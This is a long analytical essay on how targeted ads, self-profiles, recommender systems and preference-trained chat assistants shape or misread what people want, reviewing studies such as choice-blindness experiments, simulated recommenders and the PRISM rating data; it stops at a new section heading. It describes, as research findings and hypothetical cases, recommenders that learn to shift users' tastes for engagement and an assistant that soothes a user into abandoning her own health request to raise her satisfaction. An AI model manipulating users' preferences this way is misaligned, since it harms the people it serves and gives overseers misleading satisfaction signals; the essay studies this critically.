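In one experiment, 188 students spent ten minutes online, planning a trip and then browsing as they liked. All saw the same ad for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad reflected their online activity, told others that it reflected details such as their age and gender, and told the rest nothing. Students in the online-activity group were more likely to think the ad implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food, according to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how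 you view yourself* (2016). They were also keener to buy a voucher for the restaurant. Their average score was 4.18, against 3.56 for students who were told nothing and 3.39 for the age-and-gender group (Marsden, *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%*).

Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* describes the other three. Students who thought their browsing had brought them an ad for a luxury watch rated themselves as more sophisticated than students who saw it as an ordinary ad. People who thought their browsing had brought them an ad for an environmentally friendly speaker rated themselves as greener. They were also more likely to donate to an environmental charity, which matters because donating had nothing to do with buying a speaker. The fourth ad presented hot chocolate as either an outdoor or an indoor drink. The outdoor version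 had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities.

No advertiser had studied anyone's browsing in these experiments, so the effects came only from participants' belief that one had. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers compare the ads to labels. In a classic experiment, people who had just donated to charity were more likely to donate again if someone called them charitable. A student learns little about herself from an ad aimed at everyone her age, but if she thinks a company has gone through her searches and concluded that she is sophisticated, the ad seems like evidence that she is.

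Marsden prefers another explanation, that the caption only reminds people of things they have done and so brings related behaviour to mind. The restaurant study cannot rule this out, because only the caption about online activity mentioned anything the students had done. Under both explanations, the ad has its effect only if the person has done something relevant in the past.

That would explain why the outdoor ad failed with people who had no interest in the outdoors. They could see that the label didn't match what they remembered of themselves. In the researchers' example, someone who searches for "how to microwave dinner" will probably dismiss an ad for an upscale restaurant as a mistake. But an ad accurately targeted at someone who dislikes outdoor activities can make that person feel even less outdoorsy, according to a passage that Oetting quotes.

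The labels were also mostly flattering. B&T's *targeted ads impacting self esteem* quotes the researchers as saying that earlier studies had found little effect from negative labels, so people may reject unwelcome labels as well as implausible ones. The effect also requires people to know about the targeting. Surveys from the time found that between 6% and 37% of people recognised the small blue icon that marks targeted ads. Everyone who opens a feed named "For You" can see from the name that it is targeted.

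The ads changed people for whom the label was already partly true. An auditor who later compared people's profiles with their self-descriptions would therefore find good agreement, but could not tell how much of it the ads had produced.

### Choices that people never made

People in the advertising studies could check a label only against a general sense of their past behaviour. Other experiments have given people a false account of a choice they made moments earlier. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

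Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with the kind of judgement that companies use to train chat assistants. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed only the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 91% pass. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four.

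People's written reasons suggest that they had taken on fewer than 91% of the false preferences. Wu used language models to sort the reasons by which answer they described, then checked the results.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
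| Gave reasons too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with the Devil. The answer swapped in for it claimed that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". More often, though, participants gave reasons for their original choice. One wrote about the details in their chosen answer on Columbus when only the rejected answer was on the screen. This participant had either missed the swap or let it pass, and had kept the original preference.

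Even the 21% may not have adopted anything. The form required a reason of a minimum length, and the easiest way to write one was to describe the text on the screen. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have put it down to a fault in the website.

Many of the original choices were probably also weak. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. People notice more swaps when they care about the subject. Wu reports that participants in earlier studies of moral and political attitudes caught between a third and a half of the swaps, but many still defended a position they had rejected minutes before.

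An experimenter has to observe what people do next to show that they have adopted a swapped preference. Wu did not ask participants to choose between the same answers again, so the study tests whether people notice a swap but provides little evidence about whether they adopt the swapped preference. The evidence for adoption comes from two older experiments that Wu cites. In one, a swapped preference between faces carried over into later choices. In the other, people's voting intentions shifted after researchers secretly reversed their answers to political questions.

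This matters even if no feed swaps anyone's choices. A user model contains thousands of clicks that the user has forgotten. If an app told the woman who watched videos about lymphoma that she had shown an interest in medicine and asked her to confirm it, her "yes" would be weak evidence of that interest, even if she could give a reason.

### When the person may be mistaken

In all the experiments with made-up attributions, a participant's agreement with an attribution was no evidence that it was true. Outside the laboratory, the system may be right and the person wrong, because people misjudge themselves. For example, a man may sincerely say that he never interrupts when a hundred meeting transcripts show that he does.

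In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) let 20 employees of a large organisation dispute such a record. The program, ASPECT, profiles how someone communicates so that an AI agent could write on their behalf. A language model searches 90 days of a person's meeting transcripts and chats for examples of 23 traits, such as humour and talkativeness. It then scores the person from 1 to 5 on 92 statements from a standard questionnaire, such as "I like to talk a lot". The participants first rated themselves on the same statements, then saw both sets of scores side by side, with the model's reasons and excerpts from their own conversations.

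At first the two sets agreed poorly. They matched exactly 24% of the time and differed by 1.39 points on average, while pairs of random numbers from 1 to 5 would match 20% of the time and differ by 1.6. The profile was better at predicting which statements suited a person more than others, with an average correlation of 0.39.

Participants then reviewed the traits one by one, for a total of 411 reviews. They agreed with the profile in 141 and gave no clear verdict in 55. In the other 215, they rejected the profile's score 142 times, settled on something in between 42 times, and adopted the profile's score 31 times. These counts are approximate, and the paper elsewhere reports 99 cases of middle ground.

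Some of the changes look like real corrections. One participant, who had said that they didn't often make people laugh, changed their mind after seeing examples of it. Another decided that they had underestimated how much they talk. A transcript is better evidence than memory on questions like these. Many of the rejections look equally sound. The model had mistaken sarcasm for sentimentality and a project manager's talk of risk for personal worry, and it had attributed other people's remarks to the host of a meeting.

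Other changes are more doubtful. Several participants decided that they were more organised speakers than they had thought, and one said, "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". But the profile rated people as more structured than they rated themselves by 1.39 points on average, and its scores did not distinguish the more structured participants from the less structured, as judged by their own ratings. All 20 may have been too modest, but those who changed their minds may also have done so because the score was pleasant, and nearly everyone received one like it.

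The evidence was also one-sided, because the model was instructed to find instances of each trait. Almost anyone's messages over ninety days will contain a few jokes. One participant, looking at examples of brief and lengthy messages, wanted to know whether there were 75 of one kind and only one or two of the other. Shang and colleagues suggest that future versions should also look for evidence against each score.

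One comparison gives the profile some support. Participants ranked three replies to invented workplace situations without knowing how the system had produced them, so they could not have been deferring to the profile. They ranked the reply based on the profile first 42.5% of the time, a generic reply 32.5%, and a reply based on their self-ratings 25%. However, the profile-based replies also drew on excerpts from the person's real conversations, which may have helped more than the profile's scores did.

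Even an accurate profile of this kind describes what people do, which may not be what they want. One participant agreed that they talked a lot in meetings but added that "it doesn't necessarily mean I'm very comfortable when I talk a lot". This participant might not want an agent to talk as much on their behalf.

Someone who changes their mind after seeing a profile may have been corrected by it or may have been swayed by suggestion. Telling these apart requires knowing how the person would have responded to a false profile, but ASPECT showed participants only the scores that the model had really inferred. A further study could raise or lower some scores at random and have the model find excerpts to support the altered scores. If participants adopted the altered scores as often as the real ones, their agreement would be a response to suggestion. If they mostly rejected the altered scores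 but still adopted the real ones, the excerpts would probably have taught them something about themselves.

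## Recommenders that change preferences, and which preferences then count

Most people in these experiments saw a prediction or a label only once or twice. A recommender selects thousands of items for each user and learns from the responses, so over time it could learn which selections change what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model doesn't include this effect because it treats tastes as fixed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a feed that changed its users' tastes. They estimated these changes from records of what users saw and chose, then trained a version of the feed to cause less change.

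An induced preference shift is a change that a recommender's choices cause in what a person wants. Such shifts can raise engagement because some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more videos suit them or because the people who hold them engage more. A growing number of recommenders use reinforcement learning, which tries out choices and keeps those that raise the total reward over a long period. If moving people towards an easier taste raises total engagement, this training favours doing so, even though no designer asked for it.

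### How the simulation works

The simulation represents items and tastes as lists of numbers, as matrix factorisation does, but here each list gives only a direction, like the hand on a dial. An item's value is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the user's. The value is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

The simulated users start with tastes around 130° and tend to choose the items they value most from the feed. They expect the feed to show more of what they have just seen, and their tastes then drift towards ones that would make them happier with that expected feed. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule for how tastes change from an economic theory in which people adjust their preferences partly for convenience. They also made users choose more predictably when their tastes are near 270° and, to a lesser extent,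 near 80°, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them.

A real platform can observe what it showed people and what they chose, but not their tastes. Before launching a new policy (a rule for choosing what to show), it would have to estimate how that policy would affect those tastes. The method does this in three steps.

1. Train a model on past records to guess each user's current taste. Nobody can check the guess directly, so the training judges it by how well it predicts the user's next choice.
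2. Let the new policy pick a screen of items for a simulated user, and use the guessed taste to simulate a choice.
3. Add the screen and the choice to that user's history, guess the taste again, and repeat. The average over many runs shows where tastes would go.

A variant estimates a person's initial preferences from their later behaviour. It then uses these to estimate what the same person would want now if the platform had used a different policy all along.

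The first step needs a rule that connects tastes to choices, and Carroll and colleagues assume they know it. They acknowledge that different tastes could produce identical choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it is impossible to infer such a rule from data alone. With the right rule, the model's estimates were nearly as good as those of an ideal observer who knew exactly how tastes change. The estimates remained good when the rule was slightly wrong and got worse as the error grew.

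### The baseline and the penalty

To measure how much a feed has changed people's tastes, we need to know what those tastes would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The first is the user's initial tastes, which is a crude baseline because people's tastes also change without a feed. The second is the user's "natural" shift, which they would ideally define as how the user's tastes would develop if the user could see and consider everything available. Since nobody can do that, they substitute the tastes the user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

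They measure the distance from a baseline through the items that users end up choosing:

D = (value of those items to the user's actual taste) − (value of the same items to the baseline taste)

D is large when people like what they get only because the feed has changed them. The penalised objective is engagement minus a multiple of D for each baseline. In the experiments the multiples are such that it reduces to a sum with equal weights:

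value to actual taste + value to initial taste + value to natural taste

A hypothetical user's preferences start at 130° and would have drifted to 80° if she had seen random items. One feed moves them to 270° and another leaves them at 105°, and each serves her items that match the preferences she ends up with.

| | Actual taste | Initial taste | Natural taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed that moves her to 270° | 1.00 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |
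| Feed that leaves her at 105° | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.81 |

She is perfectly satisfied with either feed, so a measure of current satisfaction cannot separate them. The other two columns can.

### Results with and without the penalty

Carroll and colleagues trained long-term recommenders to maximise the total over many steps, and short-sighted ones to maximise only the next response. The table gives average totals per user.

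| Recommender | Actual taste (engagement) | Initial taste | Natural taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement and moved users' tastes into one region of the dial, far from where they had started. The items users ended up choosing were worth about nothing when judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system can shift preferences without planning to.

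The penalty kept tastes much closer to both baselines but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The higher sum is expected, because the training maximised it.

The method still worked when the recommender could learn only from the estimated users and not from the "real" simulated ones, which is stronger evidence for it. The penalised version then scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. But the estimates put the unpenalised feed's score too high, at 7.17. They suggested that people would have mildly liked its items with their natural tastes (1.48), when in fact they would have disliked them (−1.83). A platform relying on these estimates would have picked the better feed but underestimated the harm done by the worse one.

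These results come from simulated users in a setting designed to reward the recommender for shifting their tastes. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate users in this way.

### When later satisfaction looks like success

If a platform with the unpenalised long-term feed asked its users whether they liked what they saw, they would truthfully say yes, because the feed would already have changed their tastes. A survey can show that a system has misread its users' preferences, but this one would not show that the feed had changed them.

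Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries is easier than continuing to encourage her to eat vegetables, so it soothes them. Alice goes back to fast food, feels fine about it and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the time of her original request.

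The paper represents a person as having several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, which scores everything the system might do. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now scores each round −100 if he sees them and 10 if he doesn't. Seeing them makes him a believer, who scores each round 100 if he sees them and −100 if he doesn't. These scores give the following totals over three rounds.

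| Whose scores count | Never shown conspiracy theories | Shown them every round |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is in each round | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The system should leave Bob alone if his initial preferences count, but convert him if his preferences in each round count, because two rounds of enthusiasm outweigh one of dismay. Converting him would not be worthwhile over only two rounds. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states and a change that cannot be undone. If higher average satisfaction is possible after the change than without it, a system that maximises satisfaction, judged by the person's preferences at each moment, will cause the change provided it plans far enough ahead.

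### Eight standards and how they fail

The 2024 paper compares eight answers to the question of which preferences a system should satisfy.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person at the start | Obstructs later changes of mind |
| Current | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Rewards this even more, since earlier objections count for nothing |
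| Natural | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained | The person at each moment, provided that the system leaves their preferences as they would have been without it | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Short-sighted | The person now, ignoring later effects | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
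| Unanimous | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system loyal to someone's initial preferences can still have reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and being a poet wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him on until he becomes a poet. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his initial preferences. The same standard would also keep Bob a believer if he already was one when the system first learned his preferences, because the system would pull him back each time he began to doubt.

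Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some reasons to influence people, since the system no longer gains from persuading them over a long period. But a system that plans only one step ahead also ignores later harms, such as when clickbait gets a good response today but makes people distrust the feed next month.

The unanimous standard is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system. Among those policies, it picks one that cannot be made better for one version without being made worse for another. The standard extends a test by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off after it. Pettigrew objected that successful manipulation would pass this test, and proposed that people must approve both before and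 after the nudge. The case of Bob the believer would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's.

Pettigrew's stricter test also blocks influence that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She would hate the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy she will want the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same scores as Bob. Anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone must therefore rely on something other than the scores.

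The designer here knows what the person wants in every state of mind, unlike the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, but still can't say which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues concede that a fuller description might separate the two cases, for example by including the fact that Bob's new preferences rest on false beliefs while Diana's come from feeling better. But someone would have to decide which of these facts matter. They add, more hopefully, that people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory that settles such questions.

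### Endorsement, history and adaptation

Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what the scores leave out. We can compare them using the case of the woman with the lymphoma videos. Her friend's results came back clear, but the app kept showing her videos about illness. A year later she follows patients' video diaries every evening. She used to watch films about long-distance walks, which the feed no longer shows her, and she says she has lost interest in them.

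Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account depends on what people want to want. Sider explains its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the desire that actually produces action. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants this desire not to move him, so when he takes the drug he acts on a will he does not want. Frankfurt calls a being a wanton if it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. On this account, the taste for diaries is the woman's own if she wants it to move her, however she acquired it.

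Frankfurt's test ignores how a preference arose, which is a weakness when a system can also influence second-order attitudes. Bob the believer wants to be shown conspiracy theories even if he were to stop believing in them, so he seems to endorse his new state wholeheartedly. Carroll and colleagues mention a partial answer from the economist David George, who argued that most changes affect only first-order preferences. If a feed gives someone a new craving but doesn't change her view of which cravings to have, Frankfurt's test can still show that she doesn't want to have it.

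John Christman added a historical condition to this kind of theory (Quante, 2012, *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*). In his 1991 version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended (quoted in Mele, 2020, *History and Personal Autonomy*). Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational. In his later version, the test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on how it arose. To apply this test, we would have to tell the woman why the app kept choosing illness videos. If the reason was that frightened people watch for longer, she might well disown the taste.

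She might also be right to keep the taste, because disapproving of how a taste began is not always a reason to give it up. Christman himself noted that someone can love playing the piano and hate the way he learned.

In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which adjust to a person's options without the person noticing. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes are sour because he cannot reach them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to be content with what one has, and from learning through experience. Someone who has tried both town and country and found that she prefers the town should still prefer it when the country becomes available again, whereas the fox may want the grapes as soon as he can reach them.

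The woman lost interest in walking films after the feed stopped offering them. Elster's account applies more to this loss than to her new taste for diaries, but still only imperfectly, because she could have searched for "walking" at any time, whereas the fox couldn't reach the grapes.

The accounts disagree about her in three cases. If she is glad to be someone who follows the diaries but would be appalled to learn why the app chose them, the taste is hers on Frankfurt's account but not on Christman's. If she is glad and the history doesn't bother her, she passes both tests, but Elster would suspect that she had merely made do if she dropped the diaries within a week of seeing walking films again. If she wishes she could stop watching but doesn't mind how it started, because she looked up the first diaries herself, then on Frankfurt's account she is acting on a will she does not want, like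 the unwilling addict. Christman's 1991 conditions could still count that desire as autonomous.

Each account also calls for different evidence. Frankfurt's requires asking her whether she wants to have the taste. For Elster's, a platform could put walking films back into the feeds of a random half of users like her and see who returns to them. Christman's is the hardest to apply, because someone has to explain to her accurately how the taste arose and then judge her reaction. The experiments with invented labels showed how readily people accept what others tell them about themselves, so an inaccurate explanation could lead her to disavow or endorse the taste without that reaction being evidence of whether it is her own.

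### The objection that nothing is neutral

Other influences had shaped the woman's tastes before she came to the app. Perhaps she liked films about walking because her father took her up hills as a child, or because a magazine made walking look glamorous. Something shapes every preference, so a critic may ask why a feed's influence should count as interference when a father's does not.

The objection is a strong one against the idea of a "natural" baseline. In the simulation, content was spread evenly across all tastes, so a random selection favoured none of them. On a real platform, a random selection would favour whatever people upload most. Researchers who study how feeds amplify content have compared them with chronological feeds, other recommenders, random selections and no platform at all, and they disagree about which comparison is right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits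 on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline, and argues that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. A thirteen-year-old's tastes will change a lot in a year whatever the feed does, so she would need a different limit from her parents.

But a platform can measure its influence against any stated baseline, even one that isn't neutral. It can find out whether its feed makes people want more illness videos than a chronological feed would, just as a trial can compare a new drug with an older one. Designers who penalise every departure from the baseline, however, treat it as the way people ought to develop. They would also penalise a feed for introducing someone to a kind of music she came to love and would never have found by herself. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback in their 2022 paper, on the grounds that a cautious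 system should stay near shifts there is reason to trust.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that processes differ even if none is neutral. A music teacher who wants a pupil to enjoy Bartók can say so, the pupil can give up the lessons, and the teacher is trying to do her some good. The feed gives no reasons, may be hard to escape, and is optimised for engagement. The two differ in transparency, reversibility and purpose, and each difference partly supports the distinction.

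Being open about an influence makes it easier to resist, but can also strengthen it, as happened when students in the advertising experiments believed that an ad reflected their browsing. Small children get many of their lasting tastes from parents who could not have explained the process to them.

Reversibility limits the damage if a shift in preferences turns out to be a mistake, but it is a poor test of whether the new preference is the user's own. Learning to read permanently changes what people want, and Elster took lasting change as a sign of experience and easy reversal as a sign of adaptation.

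Purpose seems to me the most promising of the three, since most people would feel differently about the teacher and the feed even if both produced a love of Bartók. But the short-sighted recommender changed tastes without planning to, and an advertisement for boots can lead someone to love walking. Good intentions are not enough either. Carroll and colleagues stress that the problems in their 2024 paper would remain if designers cared only about users' welfare, and the assistant that soothed Alice was maximising her satisfaction.

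So the reply gives good reasons to scrutinise some kinds of influence more closely than others, and to put the burden of proof on a system that influences people without their noticing and for someone else's benefit. But it does not settle whether a taste someone has acquired is their own.

### Value priorities after a conversation

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users, whose tastes changed according to a rule that researchers had written. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, looked for a shift in real people after a conversation with a chatbot rather than time on a feed. They preregistered the study and recruited 200 adults in the United States.

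Each participant did three tasks, each of which involved reading a real dilemma that someone had posted online, writing advice and filling in a questionnaire about their own values. All three dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others. One, for example, concerned a better job in a city where the person's partner did not want to live. In the second task only, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 participants instead read a fixed text, compiled from the same three models' output, that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

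The questionnaire used Schwartz's list of values, with ratings from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores showed which values mattered more to them than others, and then took the difference between personal values, such as achievement, and social ones, such as caring. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, people who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal values by these amounts:

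| Chatbot | Shift right after the conversation (scale points) | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

By the end of the third task, which took about six minutes and involved no chatbot, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 and were no longer statistically significant. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values such as success and power, and participants did not report caring much less about other people. How favourably they rated their chatbot did not predict how much their value ratings shifted.

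This is good evidence that a conversation can change what people say matters to them without any attempt to persuade them. The cause is less clear, because people in the chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the task and had to type at least a few messages, so thinking harder about the dilemma may partly explain the change. Their advice reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but the priorities of those who reused more did not shift more. The dilemmas were also other people's, and participants' priorities might shift more or less easily when their own job was at stake. One short conversation also can't show the effects of regular use, which the month-long companionship trial in the next section comes closer to testing.

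Slovic's view that people construct preferences as they answer, here drawing partly on the conversation, may best describe a shift that fades within minutes. Such a shift is hardly a new set of values, but it can still matter because people often talk to a chatbot just before they decide something, and a job they accept in those minutes lasts longer than the priorities that favoured it. The timing also affects any system that asks people about their values to build a profile. Rahman and colleagues suggest asking before the conversation, or again after a delay, because an answer given straight afterwards may reflect priorities that the conversation made more prominent.

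## Chat assistants trained on users' ratings

A conversation with a chat assistant can change what people say matters to them, at least for a few minutes. Companies also use people's ratings to change the assistants. They collect thumbs-up ratings and choices between two answers, then train the model to write more answers like the ones people favoured. This treats a high rating as a sign that people want more of the same, much as a feed treats a click.

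### How ratings become behaviour

Preference fine-tuning is further training of a language model on people's ratings or choices between its answers. In the usual method, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, set out before proposing their own, a second model called a reward model learns to give every answer a score, s. It chooses scores that fit people's past choices according to this formula:

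P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

If 70 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the formula gives A a score about 0.85 higher than B's. The company then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

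Each answer gets the same score for all users, so the reward model gives everyone a 70% chance of preferring A, including the 30 people who chose B. Li and colleagues compare this to majority voting, because a language model trained to get high scores will give A to everybody.

Their personalised version adds a learned vector, or list of numbers, for each user. In its simplest form this is

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ

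where e₀ is common to all users and oᵢ is the personal part. The system puts the vector in front of the user's message, as if it were a few extra words. Training adjusts the vectors and the model together, so that A becomes more likely after the vectors of the 70 and B after the vectors of the 30. A new user gets only e₀. The personal part plays the same role as a user's list of numbers in matrix factorisation.

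### Fifteen hundred people and their ratings

To train such vectors, researchers need to know who gave each rating, but most public collections don't record it. PRISM does, and it has become a common source for research on personalised assistants. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for example, tests a personalised reward model on PRISM data.

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected data from 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first described in their own words how an AI should behave and used sliders to show how important they found qualities such as being factual, creative or safe. Most then held six conversations, two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of the study's 21 chatbots answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible"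 to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. To stop length from swaying people, the researchers instructed the chatbots to use no more than 50 words.

After each conversation in PRISM, participants rated their favourite answer on the qualities from the survey and said how much each quality had mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues found only a weak correlation between what participants said had mattered to their choices and what they said they wanted in general.

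### What people said mattered and what they rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 participants. They compared answers to the same message from the same person, so differences between people or questions could not explain the results. They measured some features of the answers as proxies for qualities in the survey, and others that the survey had not asked about. The table shows how much the rating changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, holding the other features constant.

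| Feature of the answer | Quality in the survey | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the question | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Absence of defects such as cut-off text | Well written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | Safe | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, despite the 50-word instruction. Together, the features missing from the survey accounted for ratings at least as well as the stand-ins for the qualities people had said mattered. People who said a quality was especially important to them gave hardly any extra credit for its stand-in (0.09 points on average, which could be chance).

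The result depends heavily on the stand-ins used to measure an answer's qualities, so it may not mean that people don't know what they want from an assistant. Chen and colleagues measured how "factual and informative" an answer was by counting its numbers and capitalised words. Participants did not find answers with higher counts noticeably more factual, so someone who cares about facts had little reason to reward them.

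They then measured the same qualities using other participants' opinions of each chatbot. People who put facts first gave higher ratings to chatbots whose answers other people had found factual. The average effect across the seven qualities was 0.93 points, and it disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. Much of the apparent mismatch between people's stated priorities and their ratings had come from using a computer's word counts to measure the qualities.

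This does not show that people have full insight into their own ratings. An effect of 0.93 points on a 100-point scale is small, and averaging many opinions removes noise that remains in a measure of a single answer. Chatbots that scored well on one quality also tended to score well on the others. After Chen and colleagues removed this general impression of quality, the effect fell to 0.29 points but stayed clearly above zero.

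Length may be part of what people meant by their survey responses. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Someone who asks for informative answers and then rates long ones highly may be consistent, if they use length to judge how informative an answer is. They may also be fooled by padding. The ratings fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require checking the answers for accuracy.

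People's remarks after a conversation were a better guide to how they felt about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities on the survey's sliders did not predict this. The automatic search for such requests missed most of the indirect ones, so the true link could be stronger or weaker. Still, asking users "Do you want shorter answers?" on a settings page would probably be more informative than asking how much they value being well informed.

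### When people want help with an email

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about self-knowledge. In the study, 50 people who handle a lot of email at work compared imaginary emails in pairs and chose the one for which they would rather have an AI write a draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Participants made 750 comparisons in all, then ranked the four factors by how much each had influenced them.

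Participants ranked urgency first, but across the 16 situations it had almost no correlation with their choices, while effort had a correlation of 0.60. Weighting the four factors by participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, less than weighting them equally (58.9%) or using weights based on the choices themselves (61.3%). Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't feel like writing it". They recommend that designers learn from what people do and rely less on settings pages.

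The evidence for such a sharp reversal is weak. Participants considered urgency and effort almost equally important, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 (1 being the most important), but the rule based on their rankings gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. The rule based on behaviour also had an advantage because it was tested on the same choices that had produced its weights.

Urgency may also have had opposite effects in different situations that nearly cancelled out in the average. Participants seemed to want help with urgent emails when the request was routine, but not when it was unfamiliar, perhaps because they trusted an AI less with something new. The difference wasn't statistically significant with only 16 situations, but it is another reason to be careful about saying that people were wrong about themselves.

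### How little six conversations reveal

Even when people want different things, a system needs enough evidence to learn how they differ. The PRISM participants differed most in their taste for long answers. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people gave to length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal.

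But the data were too sparse to identify those people. When the researchers split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. Their simulations showed that this would happen even if the differences between people were real and stable.

Personal information therefore did little to help predict which answers someone would prefer. A pooled model, which treated everyone alike, ordered 65.8% of new pairs of answers correctly. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra pair in 770. A better pooled model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points, or about one in 90. Adding facts such as people's age, gender and experience of AI made the predictions worse.

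The answers were too short to show much difference in taste, and a longer history might reveal more. But at this scale, an assistant's account of a user's taste after half a dozen conversations is based mostly on what people in general like.

### Training a model for each person

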